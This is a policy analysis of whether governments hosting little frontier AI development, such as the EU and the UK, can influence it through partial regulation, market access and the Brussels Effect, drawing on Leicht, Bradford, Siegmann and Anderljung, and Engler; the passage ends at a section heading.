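# Can governments that host little AI development shape it? Partial regulation and the leverage of the EU, the UK and others

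## Who builds frontier AI, and what other governments can reach

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models of the day. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models and are known in policy writing as frontier developers. Most other governments encounter the models as finished products. Their citizens and businesses use them, and failures can harm people there, but developers abroad decide what the models learn and how to test them.

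Many of these governments still regulate AI. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and other countries have written their own laws, guidance and strategies. Such regulation is partial, meaning that each rule directly binds only a fraction of the world's AI research and development. This fraction is called the rule's covered share. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether partial regulation can change how AI turns out. They disagree partly about measurement, since the EU can look negligible or important depending on what one counts.

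### National shares

Comparisons of national AI capacity often start with compute, the computing power used to train and run models. According to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), which compares published figures for the EU and six countries, the United States has 72% of the world's AI chip capacity, China 9.9%, the EU 5.1% and the UK 1.2%. Per person, the United States has about 19 times as much as the EU. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on national AI capacity, gives nearly the same numbers for the United States and China, estimated from customs records and Chinese production, so the two sources may not be independent. China's figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about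 a third of China's total compute.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a chip in Ireland or the Netherlands may belong to an American firm.

The standard count of models comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The United States produced 50 "notable" models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. France, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each, so the EU had only France's. Researchers pick the notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. They credit a model to every country where one of its authors has an institution. They also keep adding to the list. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings,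 cites later totals from the South Korean government of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea.

Not all notable models are frontier models, so this count favors countries whose developers work at a smaller scale. Europe does no better under a stricter selection. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), the columnist Soumaya Keynes counts just one European model among 64 top large language models.

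| | Share of world AI compute, 2026 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 |
| China | 9.9% | 30 |
| EU | 5.1% | 1 |
| UK | 1.2% | 1 |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 5 |

Private investment is more uneven still. Brookings puts it at nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Relative to the size of its economy, the EU invests about 5% as much as the United States, according to figures from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute. Public money does not close the gap. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion in public funding and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The five American companies named above expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital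 projects that year, much of it for AI.

The EU is much closer to the US in using AI than in building it. Individuals in the EU use generative AI at 109% of the American rate, according to a Microsoft estimate reproduced by EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, and business adoption is level with that in the US. OpenAI's compliance notice, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives an average of 185.6 million monthly recipients in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to 30 September 2026, equal to about two-fifths of the EU's population of some 450 million. The figure covers only that feature and doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's users worldwide are in the EU.

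Revenue is harder to break down by country. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's share-offering documents. That third covers all foreign markets, so the EU's share must be smaller. It could still be well above the EU's share of the world's chips, but the reported figures don't show whether it is.

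The EU is therefore a minor producer of AI but a major customer for it. A rule for every data centre in the EU would cover about a twentieth of the world's AI chips, and probably less of the world's frontier research. A rule for every company that sells AI to Europeans would cover OpenAI and Google, which together released 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but these figures don't show how much of the companies' research it would change. The UK has fewer chips, with 1.2% of the world's total, and a smaller market of roughly 70 million people.

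### Where a rule can attach

Laws can regulate frontier AI at several stages: the inputs to training (such as chips), the training itself, the developer's internal use of the model, its release on a market, and its use by customers. Governments without a frontier developer can reach some of these stages far more easily than others.

Chips are the most important input here. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and firms in Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, optics, wafers and memory. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding it stops the steps after it. Governments can require licences for exports from their territory, so only the few that host chokepoint suppliers have this legal leverage over AI development. They share it with the United States, whose export rules extend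 to some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology.

A country can host part of an industry by being home to a firm's headquarters or to the physical activity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which of these connections each country has to each element. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while work on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam hosts four positions on its territory, including chip assembly and testing, but its own firms hold only one. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection is enough by itself to give a government control.

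The state that hosts the data centre where a model is trained can regulate the training, and so can the state where the developer has its headquarters. For frontier models, both are usually the United States or China. Any other government has to act indirectly, by making sale of the model conditional on something the developer does during training, such as running a safety test or keeping a record of the data. Training is worth influencing because much about the model is fixed by the end of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, and every product that other companies build on the model inherits the result.

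Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before release or without any release. Its engineers might have the model write code or run experiments. Nobody abroad buys anything at this stage, so a foreign government has no sale to attach conditions to. Internal use is therefore the hardest of the five points to reach, unless the developer does some of this work on that government's territory.

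Release is much easier for other governments to regulate. Any state can set terms for market access, which is permission to sell or offer a product within its borders. How much control this gives depends on how a model is released. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers that the developer can close to customers in a given country. The next most common form was unrestricted open weights, where the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to copy. A government can fine a developer that does business on its territory for publishing those files, but it cannot recall copies already made.

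The developer's home government can also act abruptly at the point of release. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. So when a foreign regulator threatens to close its market to a product, the developer's home government can withhold that product too.

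Every government can regulate how customers use AI, because the hospital, bank or employer using it is on its own territory. Some rules that apply at the point of use also bind the foreign supplier. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts stricter duties on any service with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced that ChatGPT had passed that number (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks related to illegal content. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the law, and it did so because of its number of European users, regardless of where OpenAI had trained the model.

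The AI Act covers both the release and use of AI. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Developers of the most capable of these models, which carry what the Act calls "systemic risk" (large-scale dangers), have extra duties. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

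Few other governments have tried anything similar. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. The EU was the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally required model developers to evaluate their models. These findings show what governments have chosen to do, which may be less than they could do. The AI Act shows that a government can write such a requirement into law without hosting the developers, though the requirement may still fail in practice.

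### Middle powers and the boundary cases

Many writers call the governments in this position "middle powers". The term comes from international relations, where its meaning is contested, but the literature on AI has narrowed it to countries other than the United States and China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) assumes dependence on American and Chinese technology and recommends four ways to manage it: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, sharing control with other countries, or spreading the risk by using AI from several countries.

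Most authors reserve the term "middle power" for advanced economies. Schwab and colleagues drop that condition because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They count a jurisdiction as a middle power if, at 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That threshold comes from the definition of a frontier model in Senate Bill 53, a 2025 Californian law. "Non-frontier jurisdiction" is a plainer name for the same thing. The test depends on outside estimates because several leading developers do not publish their training compute. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

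France and Canada come close to hosting frontier developers. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. France can therefore regulate a domestic model developer, but not a frontier one. Brookings notes that Mistral's independence is also limited because it relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

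The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's most advanced models, has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. Whether the UK counts as hosting a frontier developer depends on whether one goes by the laboratory's location or its owner's. Stanford HAI go by the owner in their ranking of companies and list DeepMind's research under Google. Both matter to a regulator, because British law applies to the people and offices in London, and the government has an institute that tests frontier models, but Alphabet can decide where to put its chips and its money. The UK is a non-frontier jurisdiction when classified by ultimate ownership, though it has more frontier development within its reach than France or Canada does.

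Sceptics argue that countries with little AI development cannot steer frontier development through their own rules, because the developers, and the governments with power over them, are elsewhere. Others reply that developers will follow the rules of a market as large as the EU rather than lose access to its customers. Still others hope that a coalition of governments without frontier developers might use its control over chipmaking supplies to gain a say in how the most capable models are built.

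## The sceptical view: rules made outside the frontier cannot steer development

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that governments outside the United States and China cannot change how companies in those two countries build frontier models, and should stop trying. Leicht studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He wrote the essay for AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy groups that worry most about catastrophic harm from very advanced AI. Some of them helped shape the EU's AI Act and others have lobbied governments elsewhere, both in the hope of influencing American developers.

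Formally, the AI Act only sets conditions for selling in the EU. Leicht still counts it as regulation of development, because developers can't feasibly build a wholly separate model for Europe, and a condition on sale may therefore force them to change the model they train for everyone. But he doubts that the EU would stick to such a rule if a developer seriously objected.

### Why Leicht expects the EU to back down

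Leicht describes the AI Act as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and stuck with the assumptions of 2023. He thinks better of the part that covers frontier models, and calls the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool. But he predicts that a developer that finds a requirement too annoying can call on the US government and use its own economic weight, and he thinks substantial enforcement is unrealistic after that.

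Developers may sign a code and file reports only for as long as doing so is easy, so even a long record of compliance would not refute this prediction. Testing it requires a rule that seriously burdens a developer, for example by delaying a release. Leicht also doubts that the easy duties add much. The AI Act makes developers disclose more about their safety work, but so does California's Senate Bill 53, and he is unsure that the difference justifies the effort.

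He suggests that older EU rules did better because few politicians were watching. His example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Mid-level officials could settle the details of such a law, and companies then built compliance systems around it, which made it hard to undo once opposition grew. Each new attempt meets opposition sooner. Heads of government are now concerned with AI, and American officials watch closely for foreign rules on American technology companies.

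*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Leicht, found the same pattern in the AI Act's own history. The Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers. They had little reason to honour bargains struck under other priorities, and the Act almost failed. But it passed, and the same political attention produced the rules that matter most for frontier developers. Legislators added those rules, the chapter on general-purpose models, only after ChatGPT had made AI famous.

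### American retaliation

Leicht sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Defying foreign regulators wins votes at home, and Washington considers control over its AI development a strategic necessity. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either.

Events since January support him on American hostility. On 21 July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. They wanted him to use Section 301, a provision of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Three days later, Trump threatened to do so over a $1 billion fine on Google (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*,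 2026). The European Commission had found that Google's search rankings and its "anti-steering" rules, which discourage app makers from sending customers to offers elsewhere, broke the Digital Markets Act (Campbell, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, 2026). Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

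These quarrels are about competition and platforms, and the Commission did fine Google. They are better evidence that Washington will threaten the EU than that the EU will give in. The AI Act also has American critics. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that compliance costs and the risk of fines may discourage American companies from investing in AI and so erode the US lead over China.

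American retaliation need not involve technology. In a July 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht listed tariffs on unrelated goods and cuts in intelligence sharing, which would hurt Europe badly because of the war in Ukraine. He was discussing how Washington might respond to a rival AI project, but it could use the same threats against a regulation. The United States has already brought an unrelated issue into technology talks with Britain, raising food safety standards during negotiations over a UK–US technology agreement in December 2025.

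### The charge that outside regulation backfires

Leicht thinks the attempt to regulate from abroad also damages the cause of AI safety. He writes that advocates in the United States are often accused of wanting to import European ideas of government, and that the label "European-style" hurts them. Open talk of using foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies makes this worse, and it makes American officials wary of any international agreement, even one that would constrain the companies only incidentally.

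Advocates also lose credibility in their own countries. European governments have limited leverage over Washington and want it for trade, defence and other purposes, so a group that asks its government to use it to make AI safer for the whole world can look indifferent to the national interest. Leicht adds that safety groups have hesitated to support new European data centres, partly because they fear creating another competitor in the AI race. As a result, he argues, they have less influence on subjects where governments could use their expertise, such as national AI strategy.

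He offers little evidence for this beyond his own knowledge of the policy world. Part of his claim is a forecast, since he says Americans do not yet widely see the safety movement as a way of regulating their economy behind voters' backs. California passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025, a year after the EU passed the AI Act, so the European example did not stop an American state from regulating frontier developers. Much of the hostility in Washington also has other causes. Nagrath, for example, objects to the costs for American firms, which would exist even if no safety group had lobbied in Brussels.

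### Leicht's concessions and his second thoughts

Leicht writes in the January essay that countries outside the frontier have "real leverage" over AI development if they hold a strong position in chipmaking. He thinks using it would be economically suicidal, but that a government might do so anyway if AI had done its country enough harm. He also thinks middle powers might one day influence frontier development if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

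Leicht reconsidered part of his position after export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users in June 2026. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) wrote that sceptics like himself had too readily dismissed a future in which American allies need their own frontier developer. He estimated that creating one would cost $500 billion over four years, including about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and named the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders. They would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials from the United States, but only to protect their chip purchases. Leicht does not ask for any change in how American developers work, and he considers the modesty of the demand an advantage. He still expects no group of governments to pay for the project.

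He has not ruled out restraint among the leading countries themselves. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, he argued that pausing AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

### What Leicht would do instead

Leicht wants safety advocates in middle powers to help their countries cope with AI that others build. He starts with misuse by criminals and terrorists, who he expects will see rich populations with unprepared governments as good targets and do some of the earliest harm there. A worried US government might regulate the models, but he thinks the EU would have to pay for defences. He would like some of that money to go towards developing protective technology faster than dangerous AI capabilities advance. European governments are already rearming, which gives them a reason to fund it.

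He also worries about jobs and tax revenue. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the US government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A country that imports its AI may lose the wages while the profits go abroad. In the worst case, he writes, an uneven spread of AI could set off wars between countries that think they have gained or are about to lose an advantage.

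These plans depend on access to frontier models, which American companies could make expensive or withdraw. In a February 2026 essay on importing AI, Leicht proposes "compute for access", in which a country helps a developer build data centres on its territory and the developer guarantees the country's government and businesses access to its models in return. He told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee should at least match what American customers can buy, and that a host would need to get a large data centre running within about 18 to 24 months to interest developers.

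The US government can override the proposal, a weakness Leicht also identified in European regulation. He hopes that developers with data centres abroad would lobby Washington to protect their contracts. His interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that developers would be powerless if the government was determined to restrict access. Leicht answered that the deals mainly protect ordinary commercial access, where security fears are weaker, and that access to more restricted models would also require shared security standards. But in *The Moonshot* he had written that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration. If so, Washington may be able to override an access agreement as easily as a European regulation.

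*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a Carnegie paper, develops the economic side of this programme. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. The paper assumes that middle powers do not control whether or how anyone builds frontier AI, but can still compete in using it in their economies and public services. The summary from the Foundation for American Innovation lists four problems that middle powers would have to solve: how to secure lasting access to imported models, how to reform public institutions, which valuable bottleneck in the AI economy a given country could occupy, and how to support citizens as income moves from wages to capital and abroad to the countries where companies build AI.

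### Sceptics who want worldwide rules

Other sceptics want much stricter rules than the AI Act, but doubt that national rules would work because developers elsewhere would carry on. Leahy and Alfour make this case in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI that could outdo humanity as a whole). They discuss a proposal to stop building new data centres in the United States. AI companies could respond by improving their algorithms, using existing data centres or building abroad, and Chinese companies could continue as before. Algorithms have already improved a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent model now costs about $73. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so if such a limit would fail there, a similar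 one in the EU or the UK would presumably achieve even less.

Leahy and Alfour prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country gives up an advantage alone. But they think any country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others, because nobody could control it.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California believes that a single superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction, so one reckless project outside such an agreement could undo everyone else's caution. If only some countries joined, researchers might move to those that stayed out. Even a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the runner-up would catch up and continue. MIRI nonetheless thinks a coalition could succeed without every country if it included the United States,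 China and the places that control chipmaking, since it could deny chips to the rest. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that leaders who understood the danger would want to join, and that members might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead.

Leicht thinks such a treaty is very unlikely. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that no major AI power has enough reason to accept limits in advance, and that governments will at most make narrow agreements after something has gone wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also suggests that a lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis.

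Evidence against one of these positions may not count against the other. If the European Commission made a frontier developer change its model despite American threats, Leicht's prediction would be wrong, but MIRI could still object that the rule did not bind every developer. That objection applies mainly to dangers that one careless developer can impose on the whole world, whereas a rule on illegal content can protect Europeans even if no other government adopts it.

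### Replies to the political claims

Governments have kept regulating AI despite the competition. The EU, China, Japan and South Korea have all passed AI laws in recent years, and China's include rules on deepfakes and on labelling AI-generated content. Supporters of international rules also cite the nuclear treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during the Cold War. These examples show that rivalry does not make regulation impossible. They are weaker evidence against Leicht's argument, which concerns rules for another country's developers, because China was regulating its own companies and the nuclear treaties bound the governments that held the weapons.

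Critics also worry that defeatism is self-fulfilling. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls *The Moonshot* the best thing written on its subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The same could happen with regulation. A developer that expects the EU to back down has more reason to resist the rules and less reason to prepare to comply, and its resistance makes the EU more likely to back down. Confidence in Brussels could interrupt that cycle, but American tariffs would still cost European exporters just as much.

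A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that Britain first ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban, since it says Britain cannot solve the problem alone. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's London staff only while Alphabet kept the work there.

### Which claims can be tested

Leicht's prediction about enforcement is the easiest to test. It is wrong if the Commission imposes a costly requirement on a frontier developer and keeps it in place after an American threat. To test his claim about political attention, researchers would have to compare the foreign effects of EU laws that passed quietly with those of laws that passed amid controversy. Two laws, the GDPR and the AI Act, are too few for that comparison, and the AI Act has had much less time to take effect.

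The backfire claim is harder to test. A survey could show whether Americans like an AI safety bill less when they learn that it resembles a European law, but not which treaties American officials would have accepted if advocates had kept quieter. For those who want worldwide rules, the relevant measure is leakage, meaning how much of the activity that a rule suppresses reappears where the rule does not apply.

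Leicht's advice also rests on a judgement about priorities. An advocate could accept all his predictions and still prefer a small chance of preventing a global catastrophe to a better chance of protecting one country. Leicht anticipates this objection and replies that the economic and strategic problems of middle powers are just as urgent, and that the safety movement has too few people and too little money to pursue both.

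## The market-access view: developers follow the rules of a market they will not give up

Companies sometimes follow European rules in countries where no law requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. If it extends to frontier AI, the EU could influence developers it does not host, as long as they want European customers. European governments have hoped for this. The Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote on laws, announced when it approved the AI Act in 2024 that the law "can set a global standard", according to the academic article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*.

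### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford built on earlier research about California, which has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. Companies that had to meet those rules there often found it cheapest to make all their products to the same standard. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, Bradford argues that, under five conditions, the EU has a similar effect on companies worldwide.

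The EU's leverage over a company depends partly on how much the company sells there compared with elsewhere, and how easily it could find other buyers. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars hardly affected them. Korean and Japanese carmakers sold many there and adapted.

The government also needs the capacity to regulate, which means expert staff and the legal power to punish companies, including by shutting them out of the market. In 2014 Bradford thought few governments besides the EU and the United States had this capacity.

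The market's rules must be strict, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones as well. Until the 1980s the strictest consumer and environmental rules were often American, and European companies adjusted to them.

The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move. A tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres, but tighter EU food safety rules don't cause Europeans to emigrate.

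Finally, the product must be hard to split by market. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had cleared the deal, but the two American companies could not merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe, or a matter of cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the products. Film distributors, by contrast, could easily sell different DVDs in different regions. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said this condition best explains why companies follow one standard worldwide in some cases and not in others. She added that some companies keep a single version for the sake of their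 reputation, because they don't want to signal to other customers that they care more about Europeans.

Under ordinary extraterritorial law, any company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, wherever it is based. If OpenAI gives its European users a notice that the AI Act requires, it is just obeying the Act. A de facto Brussels Effect occurs if OpenAI also gives the notice to users in Texas or Japan, where the Act does not apply. The effect is de jure if Texas or Japan then passes a similar law, perhaps because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

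These cases are easy to confuse. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. That would suggest de facto influence if the companies had also changed their products, but a citation doesn't show that they have. Companies based abroad can also be legally bound by the Act.

Bradford also distinguished the effect from coercion. The EU does not threaten foreign governments, and foreign companies adapt reluctantly because losing European customers would cost them more than complying. She thought foreign governments could do little about this and that sanctions were an imperfect weapon. She saw division inside the EU as the greatest check on its regulatory power.

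Bradford developed her theory before Trump's tariff threats. If Leicht is right that such pressure can make the EU drop a rule, the size of the EU's market won't make developers follow it.

### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for the AI Act

The most detailed application of the theory to AI is *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, which analyses the draft AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021. They use "Brussels Effect" more loosely than Bradford does, to mean any spread of EU rules abroad, including through trade conditions and negotiation, and they treat the effect as a matter of degree.

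By one estimate, the EU made up at least 15% of the world's AI market. That was its share of world GDP, while estimates based on AI spending and on software sales were 20% and 22%. But the main duties in the draft AI Act applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated were 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market. The Commission expected the duties to add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, and a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%.

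Siegmann and Anderljung added that an EU rule can spread through companies only if the same companies sell inside and outside the EU, and that it spreads more easily if there are few of them. Large multinationals dominate AI, but many high-risk uses are in local markets or in government, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected the spread to differ by type of system.

| AI covered by the draft Act | Would companies follow the rules outside the EU? | What it depends on |
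|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Whether the requirements are new |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausibly | Whether buyers see compliance as a sign of quality, and how regional the industry is |
| Legal software and remote biometric identification | Perhaps | Whether the EU's requirements become the accepted standard |
| Credit scoring, education and policing | Probably not | Whether these regional markets become global |
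| Foundation models | Likely for some | Whether the final Act covers them, and whether compliance changes how developers train them |
| Disclosure that content or a chatbot is AI | Likely for some | Whether customers value disclosure |

The draft Act had no special rules for foundation models, which are roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might still adapt these models so that products built on them would meet the high-risk rules. They also foresaw that legislators might impose duties directly on the developers, which legislators later did.

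They presented all this as tentative and gave no numerical probabilities. The report's summary sounds more confident than its detailed results. It lists some worker management systems and legal software as particularly likely cases, while the detailed results use only "plausibly" and "perhaps" for these. They found it even harder to say whether other governments would copy the Act, but thought that parts of it would likely be copied, though probably not in US federal law.

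Siegmann and Anderljung also saw ways the effect could fail. Companies might launch products later in Europe than elsewhere. The draft's territorial scope was narrower than that of the GDPR, which covers organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Chinese companies were unlikely to adopt EU rules at home, since most of the dominant ones did little business abroad and the rest already had separate products for foreign markets.

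### Applying the conditions to frontier models

The EU clearly has a large market for AI. Even 15% of world demand would be about three times its share of the world's AI chips. Whether that is enough to make developers follow a rule depends on how burdensome the rule is. A developer would hardly give up its European sales to avoid writing a safety report, but it might to avoid delaying a model worldwide for six months. A developer short of chips could also replace some of those sales by using the capacity that had served Europeans to serve customers elsewhere. A Chinese developer with few European customers would have as little reason to adapt as the American carmakers had.

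Companies that talk of leaving a market may not mean it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) gives the example of Yahoo. In 2000, a French court ordered the company to remove Nazi memorabilia being sold through its site. Yahoo's founder called the demand naive, but the company gave in when it faced considerable fines. Yahoo only had to remove a few listings, however, so the case doesn't show that a company would accept a rule that held back its main product. Bradford's curriculum vitae of May 2026 lists an unpublished paper on the subject with Eileen Li, *Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit* (Bradford, 2026).

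The EU's market is large, but its capacity to regulate frontier models is less certain. The AI Office needs people who can judge whether a developer has tested a model properly. Siegmann and Anderljung worried in 2022 that breaches of the AI Act might be harder to detect than breaches of the GDPR and that regulators might lack expertise, though they had national authorities in mind rather than the AI Office. Some early compliance was poor. Since August 2025 developers have had to publish a summary of their training data, but some offered only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, so these summaries don't show how developers will behave once it can.

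The EU's rules are stricter than US federal law, but some American states have caught up. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes laws in three states that together resemble the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 requires disclosure, New York requires developers to report incidents, and Illinois requires an independent audit. But the EU does not have to be stricter on every point. Bradford notes that when different governments are strictest on different points, a company that can't split its product may end up following a higher standard than any one of them requires.

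Strict rules also need lasting political support, and the EU's has wavered. In July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models are separate, but the postponement covers medical devices and machinery, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect most likely. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns in *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* that American pressure could push the EU into larger changes.

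In an August 2025 newspaper article, Bradford (2025) urged the EU not to follow the American retreat from AI regulation. She called the retreat a blow to people worried about the technology's risks and an opening for China to promote authoritarian norms. She also saw an opportunity for Europe to lead, which she said it should not give up out of "appeasement or misplaced fear". Her advice leaves open whether frontier developers would follow the EU's rules.

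The condition that targets cannot move clearly holds for models sold to the public, because the EU's hundreds of millions of residents will not leave to get a different chatbot. Some businesses could move work that uses AI, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would usually cost more than complying. Laboratories and data centres can move more easily, so a rule that covered only research done in the EU would not meet the condition. A rule on internal use would not meet it either, because internal use involves no European customers.

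The most disputed point is whether frontier models are costly to split by market. Training is so expensive that developers have a strong reason to train one model for everyone. Adding a filter, switching off a feature or displaying a notice in one country is much cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore ask whether compliance requires "early forking", meaning a change to the foundations of a system early in its development. A rule about labels on AI-generated images would not require this, but a rule about training data could, and if it did, it would probably affect the model everywhere.

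Companies might also adopt the Act's procedures without changing their models much. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) suggests that the Act could become the default benchmark for transparency and risk management even if no other country copies it exactly. That would be an influence, though a smaller one than changing what frontier models can do.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

Two months before Siegmann and Anderljung published their report, Alex Engler argued in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (Brookings) that the draft Act would change some products worldwide but leave many others unchanged.

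Engler expected a clear effect on AI in manufactured goods, because factories save money by making everything the same way. But he did not think the EU would write the rules for these goods alone. The Act leaves technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments can influence the rules before they apply.

For software, Engler distinguished connected platforms from local products. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn would struggle to change them for Europeans only. A company that builds separate hiring tools for different employers could follow the Act in Europe and ignore it elsewhere. He thought such companies might keep cheap practices everywhere, such as automatic logs, but drop expensive ones, such as human oversight, where nobody checked. He expected websites around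 the world to disclose that their chatbots were AI, but considered this a minor change.

Engler's disagreement with Siegmann and Anderljung is partly about definitions. Engler reserves the term "Brussels Effect" for standards the EU sets by itself, so influence it shares with others counts for less. The three mostly agree on which products would change.

Engler also wrote before ChatGPT appeared and before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. A frontier model has more in common with LinkedIn than with a custom hiring tool, since the same model serves customers in many countries. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that even local products could spread EU standards if they were built on a foundation model adjusted for the EU. Engler's point about cost still applies, though. The more a safety measure costs a developer, the more reason it has to limit that measure to Europe,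 if it can.

### Almada and Radu on exporting the wrong law

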